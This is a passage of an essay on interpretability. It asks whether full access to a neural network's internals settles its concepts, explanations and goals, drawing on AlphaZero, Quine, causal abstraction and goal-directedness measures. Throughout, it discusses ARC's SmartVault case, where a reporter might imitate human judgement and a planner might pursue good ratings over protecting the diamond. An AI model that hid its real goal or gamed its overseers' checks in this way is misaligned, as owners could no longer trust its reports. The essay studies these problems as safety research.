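DeepMind's AlphaZero is a better test in that respect, because it learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from its activations. This is some of the best evidence for convergence, because nothing in its training encouraged AlphaZero to play or represent the game as people do.

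In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that humans don't have. They took positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, so each position had a preferred line of play and several worse ones. They then searched for a direction v in the network's activations that separated the preferred line from the worse ones. If z⁺ is the network's activations at some step of the preferred line and z⁻ its activations at the same step of a worse line, v had to satisfy v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step. Of the directions that met this condition, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total absolute value, which tends to leave most entries at zero.

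Most of these directions were of no use to anyone else, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways:

1. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
2. They checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct the direction better than patterns from grandmasters' games. This removed another 27.1% of those that remained.

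Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles, then tried new ones based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying AlphaZero's lines | Solved afterwards (new puzzles) |
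|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did not change on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which seems right. The puzzles may have varied in difficulty, and studying AlphaZero's play could have encouraged the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped separate these explanations.

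One puzzle illustrates what they were learning. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked a pawn advance, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn advance exposed the black king, which made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen several moves later. Strong players know all the ideas in this plan. The new part seems to be when AlphaZero combines them, and Schut and colleagues could describe the underlying concept only loosely.

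The experiment gives some hope that people can learn concepts they lack, but its first filter selected concepts that another player could pick up from examples. Many of the 97.6% that failed probably did so because they applied to a single position, not because they were alien. Teaching is also easy to check in chess, because a student who has grasped the concept finds better moves, and anyone can play out the game. By contrast, if the SmartVault's predictor had a concept that involved the camera's memory, people could learn to apply it just as the predictor does and still not know whether it implied that the diamond was gone.

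### New words for machine concepts

If a model has concepts we lack, we may need names for them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that familiar labels mislead researchers into thinking they have found a human concept. They give the example of a "sentiment neuron" that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Calling it something like "sentiment-M" would remind researchers that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

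They also argue that further progress should widen the gap. It may have seemed to shrink while models were catching up with people, but a model that outperforms people presumably knows things that people don't.

One method adds a new word to a model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent that word. To capture a language model's own idea of a good answer, researchers had Google's Gemma score its own answers and trained the word on the contrast between high-scoring and low-scoring ones. Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when asked for one that was "extremely" good in this new sense, but when asked for one that was "extremely not" good, it refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. The new word had evidently captured something that the English word "good" doesn't convey, although the average scores differed only modestly, at 3.8 and 3.2.

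In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked models to explain such words. They trained one word to produce single-sentence answers, then asked Gemma for synonyms, which included "lack". When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4.

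The two models both took "lack" to mean "brief", an association that nobody had taught them and few people would guess. Because brevity is an ordinary human concept, this is evidence that models connect familiar words and ideas in unfamiliar ways, but only weak evidence about whether they have ideas that people couldn't grasp. Longer explanations worked much better than single words. Across seven concepts, replacing the new word with the model's own description of it produced on average 83% of the intended change in behaviour, compared with 92% for the new word.

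Hewitt and colleagues accept that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. With perfect access, we could easily name a model's concepts by defining each new word as the exact computation it stands for, but the owner of the SmartVault still couldn't tell from the names which variables concern the diamond. Barez and colleagues define a concept as any reusable unit of information, whether or not people can describe it, and say that researchers have barely begun to study concepts that fit no human category.

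### Can several translations all be right?

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine denied the assumption made so far, that a correct translation exists even if it is hard to find. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagines a linguist who meets speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The obvious translation is "rabbit", but the word could also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing won't settle it, because whoever points at a rabbit also points at its parts and at a stage of its life. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same one as before, but that requires a translation of "the same", and a linguist who prefers "rabbit part" can translate that phrase differently so that the speakers' answers still fit.

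Quine concluded that people could write several complete translation manuals that fit everything the speakers would ever say, yet conflict with one another. He also held that there is no fact about which manual is right. In *Theories and Things* (1981), he wrote that two conflicting manuals could both fit the same arrangement of every elementary particle, which means that even examining the speakers' brains would not settle the matter. If he was right, perfect access to a neural network would not settle how to translate its concepts either.

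Donald Davidson, who accepted much of Quine's view, thought that interpreters have more to go on. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), he notes that what people say depends on both what they believe and what their words mean, and that an interpreter initially knows neither. His solution, the principle of charity, is to assume that speakers are mostly right about their surroundings and look for the meanings that make this so. If they say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears, a manual that translates it as "it's snowing" makes them wrong all the time, so the interpreter rejects it. Davidson agreed that more than one manual might survive, but he compared the remaining differences to those between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which give different numbers for the same temperature.

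Donald Davidson argued in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) that we can't make sense of a wholly untranslatable language, because nothing would count as evidence that it was a language. This offers limited reassurance about AI, since AlphaZero's wins give us reason to think that its activations carry information about chess even where nobody can translate them. Davidson's argument also allows for partial failures of translation when most beliefs are shared, and a partial failure could be enough for us to miss a theft in the Eliciting Latent Knowledge example, where an AI guards a diamond.

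Quine's linguist has only behaviour to go on, whereas a reader of a network can see every step, try any input and change any number. This evidence exposes the human simulator in ARC's Bayes-net example. It doesn't rule out translations that differ as "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" do, because no experiment could tell them apart. These differences seem harmless. If a reporter used "diamond" to mean "undetached diamond parts", it would still answer "no" when asked whether a stolen diamond was in its place. The owner needs to exclude translations that give different answers to questions like that one.

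Davidson's principle of charity carries over less well. If we choose the translation that makes the predictor agree with us as often as possible, we will favor the human simulator, because it always gives the answer that people would give. A better version would choose the translation that makes the predictor right about the world, and the predictor's accurate forecasts are a good reason to think that it usually is right. But applying this version requires knowing what really happened, which nobody can check in the cases that matter, whereas Davidson's interpreter can see what the speaker is talking about.

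### Asking only plain questions

ARC replies that an overseer may not need a complete translation. Christiano and colleagues address only what they call the narrow version of the problem, which covers plain questions about the world and leaves out borderline and deeply confusing cases. A question generally qualifies if its answer would be obvious to anyone who knew all the facts.

In the early nineteenth century, for example, many doctors believed that miasma, or bad air from rotting matter, caused cholera. Suppose they had a predictor that represented bacteria in the water supply but nothing like miasma, and they asked the reporter whether a certain street had miasma. An honest reporter could take "miasma" to mean a foul smell, whatever causes cholera, or something that doesn't exist. A doctor who learned all the facts wouldn't pick one of these meanings as the correct one, and would probably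 stop asking the question.

The same doctors could have asked how many people in the street would be dead within a month. They would still have accepted the answer after learning about bacteria, because their mistake about the cause of cholera didn't affect what they meant by "dead". Asking about deaths would also have protected them better, because they would have seen that a plan had failed if it removed the smell but left the water dirty. Someone asking about miasma might have thought that plan had worked.

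Questions about whether an object is still the same one are similar. Suppose somebody burns your office chair overnight and leaves an identical one in its place. You might not notice or even mind, but if you knew what had happened, you would say your chair was gone. A reporter that answers that it is still there is wrong. Now suppose a machine replaced the chair's atoms one by one over several years. You could know every detail of this and still not be sure whether it was the same chair. The narrow version doesn't require the reporter to settle that.

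Christiano and colleagues think that answers to even the narrowest questions may be enough to give a very powerful AI an acceptable goal. Their rough idea is that the AI could keep people safe and leave them free to work out the harder questions themselves. It would need to know whether people were alive and unharmed, but it wouldn't need a finished theory of what makes a life good.

Narrow questions make the translation problem smaller but don't solve it. The builder knows that a correct answer is what an informed person would say, but has no procedure for finding "alive" or "diamond" among the predictor's variables, so the problem is still conceptual.

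### Who decides what counts as a diamond?

A sceptic can object that this standard assumes what it was supposed to explain. Saying that an informed person would give a certain answer assumes that a true boundary between "diamond" and "not a diamond" already exists and extends to situations nobody has thought about, but the problem was to find that boundary.

The objection becomes clearer if we suppose the builder succeeds in finding a training method that always produces a reporter that never says "yes" wrongly and that correctly says "yes" in at least one case people haven't labelled. The builder can add that case to the labels, train another reporter and repeat. If the method keeps working until no such cases are left, the final reporter says "yes" in every case where that is the right answer, including bizarre ones where the right answer depends on what people value. But the builder supplied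 only a limited set of labels for ordinary cases, so it is puzzling where the information about values came from. It seems to have come from the assumption that there was a true boundary between "yes" and "no" cases.

The best reply is that the boundary doesn't have to cover every case. A reporter could answer "yes", "no" or "unclear", and the SmartVault could look for plans where the answer to "Is the diamond safe?" is plainly "yes". It could avoid grinding the diamond to dust and reassembling it, so nobody would have to decide whether the result would be the same diamond. The repeated training would stop at the edge of the clear cases. That would still be very useful, because many cases, such as the perfect fake image, are clear to anyone who knows the facts but impossible for people to label from the video.

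This reply depends on the reporter recognising which cases are unclear, which may require knowing what people care about. Suppose a plan would turn an object into its exact mirror image. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original, but a mirror-image dog would starve, because its molecules would have the wrong handedness to digest ordinary food. The geometric change is the same in both cases, but it matters for the dog because people want a dog to go on living. An owner who had never heard of molecular handedness wouldn't have thought to label such a case. The owner could still catch the problem by asking whether the dog would be alive in three months, but not by asking whether every organ would be in working order after the operation, because the dog would look healthy and the true answer would be "yes".

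## Do a network's internals fix a single explanation of what it does?

Quine held that even a complete record of a speaker's brain could be compatible with several translations of what the speaker says. Researchers can test a similar claim on very small neural networks, because they can list every candidate explanation and check each one against the weights.

An explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that meets an agreed standard. The term is borrowed from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the evidence allows only one value for it. Someone who knows only that two numbers add up to ten can't identify either of them, but learning that the first is four more than the second settles both. Perfect access to a network includes every step of its arithmetic, but there may still be more than one shorter account of what that arithmetic does, in terms of variables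 that people can follow.

### Testing an explanation by swapping values

A common standard for such accounts is causal abstraction. A high-level algorithm explains a network, in this sense, if each of its variables corresponds to some part of the network's state, and if changing a variable affects the algorithm's output just as the corresponding change affects the network's. Researchers usually test this with a swap:

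1. Run the algorithm and the network on one input, and record the variable's value and the matching activations.
2. Run both on a second input, but overwrite the variable and the activations with the recorded ones.
3. Check whether the algorithm and the network now give the same output.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of activation swaps on which the network and the proposed algorithm agree. It is a stricter test than a probe because it shows what happens to the output when the information in the activations changes.

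### One small network, 45,000 explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then searched for explanations in two ways.

An exhaustive search of one network found 85 circuits that compute XOR without error when the rest of the network is removed. The search then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, by choosing a threshold above which an activation counts as 1. It found an average of about 536 valid readings per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in total.

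The other search began with an algorithm, written as a formula for XOR. The researchers looked for neurons that passed every swap for each of the formula's intermediate steps. They tried only two formulas on this network but found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they began with algorithms. None of the networks had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. That gives some hope for large models, which have to do many things, but a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. *Are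 Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that in pre-trained language models, alternative circuits are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident.

### How one neuron can be two different gates

Another XOR network from the same experiments shows how rival readings arise. One of its circuits has 24 of them. Call the two neurons in the circuit's first layer N1 and N2. N1's activation falls as more of the inputs are 1, so there are two places to put the threshold:

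| Inputs | N1's activation | "Not both are 1" (threshold −0.003) | "Neither is 1" (threshold 0.321) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | Above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| One is 1 | Between −0.003 and 0.321 | 1 | 0 |
| Both 1 | Below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |

N2 follows the same pattern, with thresholds at 0.230 and 0.693. XOR is true when "not both" is true and "neither" is false, so an explanation can read N1 as "not both" and N2 as "neither", or the other way round. Either reading gives the right output for every input.

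Swapping in an activation from a different input can distinguish the two readings of N1. When both inputs are 0, XOR is 0. We then replace N1's activation with the one it has when exactly one input is 1. If N1 means "not both", it is still true, so the output should stay 0. If N1 means "neither", it changes from true to false, so the output should become 1. The output can't be both 0 and 1, so at least one reading is wrong.

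In this network, swaps ruled out all but four of 56 formulas for XOR. Two of the four, "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))", differ only in whether a high activation counts as 1 or 0, so they are the same explanation in different words. But a real disagreement remained about location. For both formulas, "A or B" (or its opposite) could sit in either of two neurons, and both placements passed every swap.

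N1 holds a number that falls as the inputs rise, and is neither gate. Anyone with perfect access can see this. But an explanation made entirely of such statements would only repeat the network's arithmetic, and nobody could follow it for a large model.

### When any algorithm fits any network

In larger networks, a concept usually involves many neurons, so researchers convert a layer's activations into new coordinates, swap some of those, and convert back. The conversion function is called the alignment map. Most studies allow only linear maps, in effect rotations, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

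Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what follows if the map can be any reversible function, however complicated. They proved that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that performs the task, with a perfect score on the swaps. The theorem has five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer.
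- Every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network gets the task right.

Most of these assumptions are mild for a language model. Roughly, the theorem holds because the activations still identify the input. A complicated enough map can therefore compute what the algorithm would do after a swap, and pick activations that make the network do the same. Because the map itself computes the algorithm's behavior, the match is no evidence of how the network computes.

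The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible map, the algorithm perfectly matched language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. It also matched, less exactly, two small trained models that can't do the task.

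In another experiment, a small network was given two pairs of items and judged whether the items were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, the intermediate steps were easy to find in the early layers but hard to find in the third, which seemed to show where the network did the computation. This difference between layers disappeared with flexible maps.

However, the map scored badly when the test sentences contained names that were not in its training data, so at least some of these matches depend on memorising the examples.

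Philosophers have long discussed arguments that every physical system carries out every computation, if "carrying out" is defined loosely enough. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that many people expected causal requirements to block these arguments. Sutter's theorem suggests that causal requirements alone don't block them if any translation between the system's states and the computation's states is allowed.

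### Four ways for an explanation to go wrong

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem when its methods find explanations in random networks. In one test, probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT, an older language model, much more accurately than chance. But on no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the same layer with random weights.

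*Dead Salmons* separates four kinds of failure, and perfect access helps with them to different degrees:

| Failure | What happens | What perfect access would change |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, the random seed or uncorrected chance | Most of it goes away, since we can run every test as often as we like |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | We can see the bad fit, but still need a better kind of explanation |
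| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Further interventions may rule some out |
| Mismatched claim | The measurement concerns something other than the claim, as when a probe's success becomes evidence that the network computes a concept | We can measure the right thing once someone has said what it is |

The brain activity that fMRI appeared to detect in a dead salmon was an estimation error. The XOR network's rival explanations are a case of non-identifiability, meaning that more than one explanation fits the same network. Better statistics can reveal this problem but can't remove it.

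### Three accounts of the same tiny networks

Experts can disagree about how to explain a network even when nobody has searched exhaustively for rival explanations. A permutation is a way of rearranging objects, and doing one permutation after another always has the same effect as some single permutation. Several teams trained networks with one hidden layer to take two permutations of five objects and output that single permutation. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there were only 14,400 possible inputs, and the teams could observe everything the networks do.

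Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks multiply matrices. Each permutation a can be written as a matrix ρ(a), such that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab), where ab is the combined permutation. On this account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them in its hidden layer, and scores each candidate answer c by adding up the diagonal of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c. This sum is largest when c is the right answer. Scores calculated this way from just two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's actual scores, and removing the parts that the account relies on destroyed the network's performance.

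In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up and found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case that tracks whether a permutation is odd or even. Almost every neuron had the same activation for every permutation in a family, or coset, such as all those that put a particular object in a particular place. Each neuron helps rule out one family, and together they leave a single answer. Stander and colleagues argued that most of the earlier evidence fits this account equally well. They also changed the neurons so that negative inputs counted as positive, and the networks' errors shrank. The coset account explains this improvement, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

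Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but missed how they combine. In their account, the neurons' weights come from a small set of vectors that the permutations only rearrange, which implies both of the earlier patterns. To compare the accounts, they turned each into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. The program based on their own account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. The one based on the coset account gave no guarantee for any of them, though Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been too pessimistic in turning that account into a proof.

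They also repeated Stander's interventions on a network that the coset account can't fit, and got results in the same direction. So passing a set of interventions can be fairly weak evidence for an explanation.

This dispute seems closer to an engineering problem than the XOR case does. The competing explanations were incomplete rather than equally good, and further work partly reconciled them. But that took three teams, even though they could check every input to the network, and even the third explanation proves nothing for about half of the networks.

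### Would a stricter standard leave only one?

The obvious response to Sutter's theorem is to limit the map, for example to a linear one. In Sutter and colleagues' largest model, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own progress at the task, whereas flexible maps scored almost perfectly from the start. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy. The researchers share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Trusting linear maps amounts to assuming that networks store concepts linearly, and there is good evidence that some concepts aren't stored that way. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even rotations can mislead. A rotation can mix a neuron that has no effect on anything with the direction that controls whether a verb is singular or plural, making it appear that the subject's gender controls the verb.

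Requiring a map to work on new inputs is a better rule, because it excludes maps that only memorise. But someone with perfect access could fit a map to every possible input, so this rule too restricts how people may build the map.

Another reply is to prefer the shortest explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that this doesn't narrow the choice to one, and they doubt that we should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one extra node. *Dead Salmons* gives a case where preferring the shortest explanation gives the wrong answer. Two neurons, A and B, each copy an input X, which is 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either neuron is 1. The shortest explanations mention only A or only B, and nothing favours one over the other. The complete explanation mentions both, as an intervention shows. If X is 0 and someone sets B to 1, the output becomes 1, which the explanation with only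 A can't account for.

Extra interventions worked in this case, although preferring simpler explanations did not. Adding more interventions can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly, and perfect access makes every intervention possible. But an explanation that has to give the right result for every possible change to every neuron will end up about as detailed as the network. Somebody has to decide which changes a simpler explanation may get wrong, and that decision isn't in the weights.

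The least demanding reply is to accept any explanation that lets us predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. *Dead Salmons* similarly holds that once researchers have specified which questions an explanation must answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors, they can objectively assess how well each candidate does, even if several are equally good. More than one explanation may also be true, since *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that networks sometimes run several algorithms for the same task in parallel.

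None of these replies shows that access to a network's internals is enough to fix a single explanation. The last seems the most reasonable to me for safety purposes, if the remaining explanations would all lead us to take the same actions.

### When the choice of explanation matters

Tests can often distinguish between two explanations. If they predict different behaviour on some input, we can run the model on that input, and if they recommend different repairs, we can try both. Suppose neurons A and B in the last example triggered something dangerous. Someone who believed the explanation with only A would remove A, but the danger would remain because B alone is sufficient. That mistake could be serious in a real model, where other components sometimes compensate for a missing one. But with perfect access it is an engineering problem, since a test would reveal it.

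The problem is harder when we can't tell which result is correct. Two algorithms might forecast the SmartVault's video equally well, one with a variable for whether the diamond is in the room and the other with a variable for whether people watching would think so. If the theorem's conditions hold and the map is unrestricted, both algorithms match the predictor perfectly. The two variables differ when a thief leaves a perfect fake image, and the owner can run that case and read off both values. But the swaps give both algorithms the same score, so they don't show the owner which variable to call "the diamond".

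Restricting the map might exclude one of the two explanations, but it could exclude the wrong one. ARC ran into this problem when it penalized complicated reporters, because in the Game of Life example the honest translation can be longer than the imitation of a human. The same freedom in choosing a map could let one reader find a planner that protects the diamond and another find one that protects its ratings, which matters a great deal to an owner deciding whether to leave the system in charge.

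## What internal facts would give a model a goal?

The owner of the SmartVault wants to know whether its planner's goal is to protect the diamond or to get good ratings. The owner could settle this by looking inside the network only if they knew which facts about the network give the planner one goal rather than the other.

On one view, a system has a goal if it stores an objective and uses it to choose what to do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may credit a system with a goal whenever doing so helps us predict its behavior. On a causal view, a system has a goal if changing the effects of its actions would change how it acts. These definitions can classify the same system differently, and perfect access helps more in applying some than others.

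### An objective that a search consults

A satellite navigation program has a goal in the most literal sense. It lists possible routes, estimates how many minutes each would take, and picks the one with the lowest estimate. Anyone reading the code can point to the search and to the estimates it compares.

Training can produce something like this search in a network without anyone programming it in. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The paper counts an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is guided by them when it acts.

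They trained probes to predict two things about each square from the network's activations: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, so the network had already computed much of the solution. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In one level, the network began planning a plausible-looking route that wouldn't work, then replaced it with a longer one. The paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once.

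Bush and colleagues could steer the agent into a different plan by altering these internal arrows. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) tests the causal role of plans in the same kind of network, using 24,000 data points from difficult standard levels.

This is strong evidence that a network can learn to plan, but weaker evidence about goals. The arrows predict where the boxes will go, but not why the network sends them there. To find an objective like the navigation program's, we would also need to find the quantity that determines which plan the network follows. That quantity may not exist, because a network could discard blocked routes one by one without ever scoring a plan.

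Even when we can read the score a program uses, that score may not be what we mean by its goal. Simple chess programs look ahead and score positions largely by adding up the values of the pieces, such as 1 for a pawn and 5 for a rook. Taken literally, this score would make the program's goal to have more pieces. Most people would say its goal is to win, because its programmers chose to count pieces as a shortcut to winning, but the programmers' reason isn't in the code.

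Requiring a search also excludes systems that might worry us. A huge collection of reflexes would have no goal by this definition, but it could steal the diamond as reliably as a planner.

### A goal as a good prediction

Dennett's intentional stance avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require a stored objective. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases a numerical measure on it, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

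To calculate it, we first choose a utility function U, which scores outcomes. We then work out how a system pursuing U would behave at every level of competence. For each average score that a system could achieve, we take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that we assume nothing else about the system. Finally, we find which of these behaviours best predicts the real system, and measure how much better it does than random guessing:

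MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|D|) ) ]

Here π is the system's policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. Π_U is the set of most-random policies, and E_π is an average over what happens when the system follows π. The sum covers each decision D. Pa_D is what the system observes before making that decision, and |D| is the number of options.

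Suppose a block of cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes toward it 80% of the time. U is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best predictor in Π_U also goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's moves is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. For a coin flip, the average is ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moved at random would score 0.

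The measure has some sensible properties. Doubling every utility leaves it unchanged, and a system scores 0 for any outcome it can't affect. Reaching an easy goal also counts for less, because more policies would reach it by accident. In a small simulated world with a cliff, the best policy scored 37.8 when one square counted as the goal and 18.9 when four did.

One serious limit of the measure is that it doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it. A mouse that ran away from the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19, because Π_U includes policies that do worse than chance. MacDermott and colleagues note that they could give such cases a minus sign, but they leave the measure unsigned for simplicity.

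The result also depends on which outcomes we measure. If the measured outcome is the system's own actions, every policy that never acts at random gets the maximum score. A language model would then count as perfectly goal-directed toward writing whatever it writes. If the system is pursuing something nobody thought to measure, its score may be misleadingly low.

The measure also cannot reliably separate ends from means. In the SmartVault, actions affect the ratings only through the video, so a theorem in the paper implies that the system is at least as goal-directed toward the video as toward the ratings, if we allow any utility function over each.

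Perfect access would remove some practical obstacles, such as the amount of computation required, but we still wouldn't know which outcomes to measure. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly for this reason. A mouse heading for a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might even be looking for something yellow, in which case part of what makes cheese its goal lies outside its head. They conclude that a score like MEG measures how well a formal model fits a system, rather than an underlying property of the system. That seems right about the score, although people can still choose the outcomes they care about and measure how well each one predicts the system's behavior.

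### A goal as readiness to change course

A rock that happens to fit a pipe can stop the water as well as any device built for the job, but it wouldn't adjust if somebody widened the pipe. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way.

In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares. The ground is icy, so the mouse moves the way it intends 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 90% and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. The same calculation shows what happens if someone changes the ice or the cheese:

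| Chance of moving as intended | Chance the cheese is on the right | Success if it tries to go right | Success if it tries to go left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that wants the cheese, and has had time to learn about each change, will go right in the first and last rows and left in the other two. A mouse that has only a habit of going right will do so in all four. Someone who saw only the first row couldn't tell the two mice apart.

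Because the mouse needs time to learn, the definition surprisingly implies that most policies that come from reinforcement learning (training by reward) generally aren't agents once their weights are fixed, though the training process is. Kenton and colleagues compare these policies to a thermostat. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an ordinary thermostat keeps switching it on as the room gets colder. The thermostat is an agent only together with its designers, who would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring.

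This is awkward for anyone who wants to inspect a finished model. It is also unclear how the definition applies to a language model, which can read in its prompt that a tool now works differently and then use the tool differently. We could call this a new policy, or the same policy responding to a new observation. MacDermott and colleagues raise the related objection that the method requires someone to label certain variables as "mechanisms", and can find an agent in a causal model with these labels but none in essentially the same model without them.

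### One policy and three sets of wants

If we conclude from one of these definitions that a system has a goal, we still have to work out which goal it has. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that we can't determine this from behaviour alone, even if we know what the system would do in every situation. They were studying how an AI could learn the preferences of people who often act irrationally, but the mathematics applies to any policy.

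They describe a system as a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. Suppose the vault's door locks when a stranger arrives and opens for the owner. We can give a score of 1 to whatever the door does and 0 to whatever it doesn't do:

| Situation | Action | R | −R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger arrives | Lock | 1 | −1 |
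| Stranger arrives | Open | 0 | 0 |
| Owner arrives | Lock | 0 | 0 |
| Owner arrives | Open | 1 | −1 |

A rational planner picks the action with the highest score under R, so it locks out the stranger and lets in the owner. An anti-rational planner picks the action with the lowest score, so it does the same if its reward is −R. An indifferent planner also does the same, because those two responses are built in, and its reward is zero for everything. The door's behavior therefore fits three descriptions: it always achieves its goal, it always gets the worst possible result for its goal, or it has no goal. No further observation can decide between them, because they predict the same action in every situation.

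Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest description doesn't help, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest program for a person's policy is 1,000 bits long. Any planner and reward that produce the policy must contain roughly that much information, because running the planner on the reward gives the policy. The indifferent planner needs the 1,000 bits plus a few more to ignore the reward, perhaps 1,020 in all. The rational planner with R needs about the same.

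A sensible description of the person would also have to record which actions were mistakes and how bad they were. For example, it might include the fact that the person wants to be healthy but has a weakness for cake. These details could bring the description to 1,300 bits, so a preference for simplicity would favour the uninformative descriptions. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward adds only a few bits to any description, so a preference for simplicity also can't distinguish a sensible goal from its opposite.

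Armstrong and Mindermann prove the claims about the empty descriptions and the reversed signs, provided that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture that sensible descriptions are more complex, citing how much people disagree about what counts as irrational.

### Does reading the mechanism break the tie?

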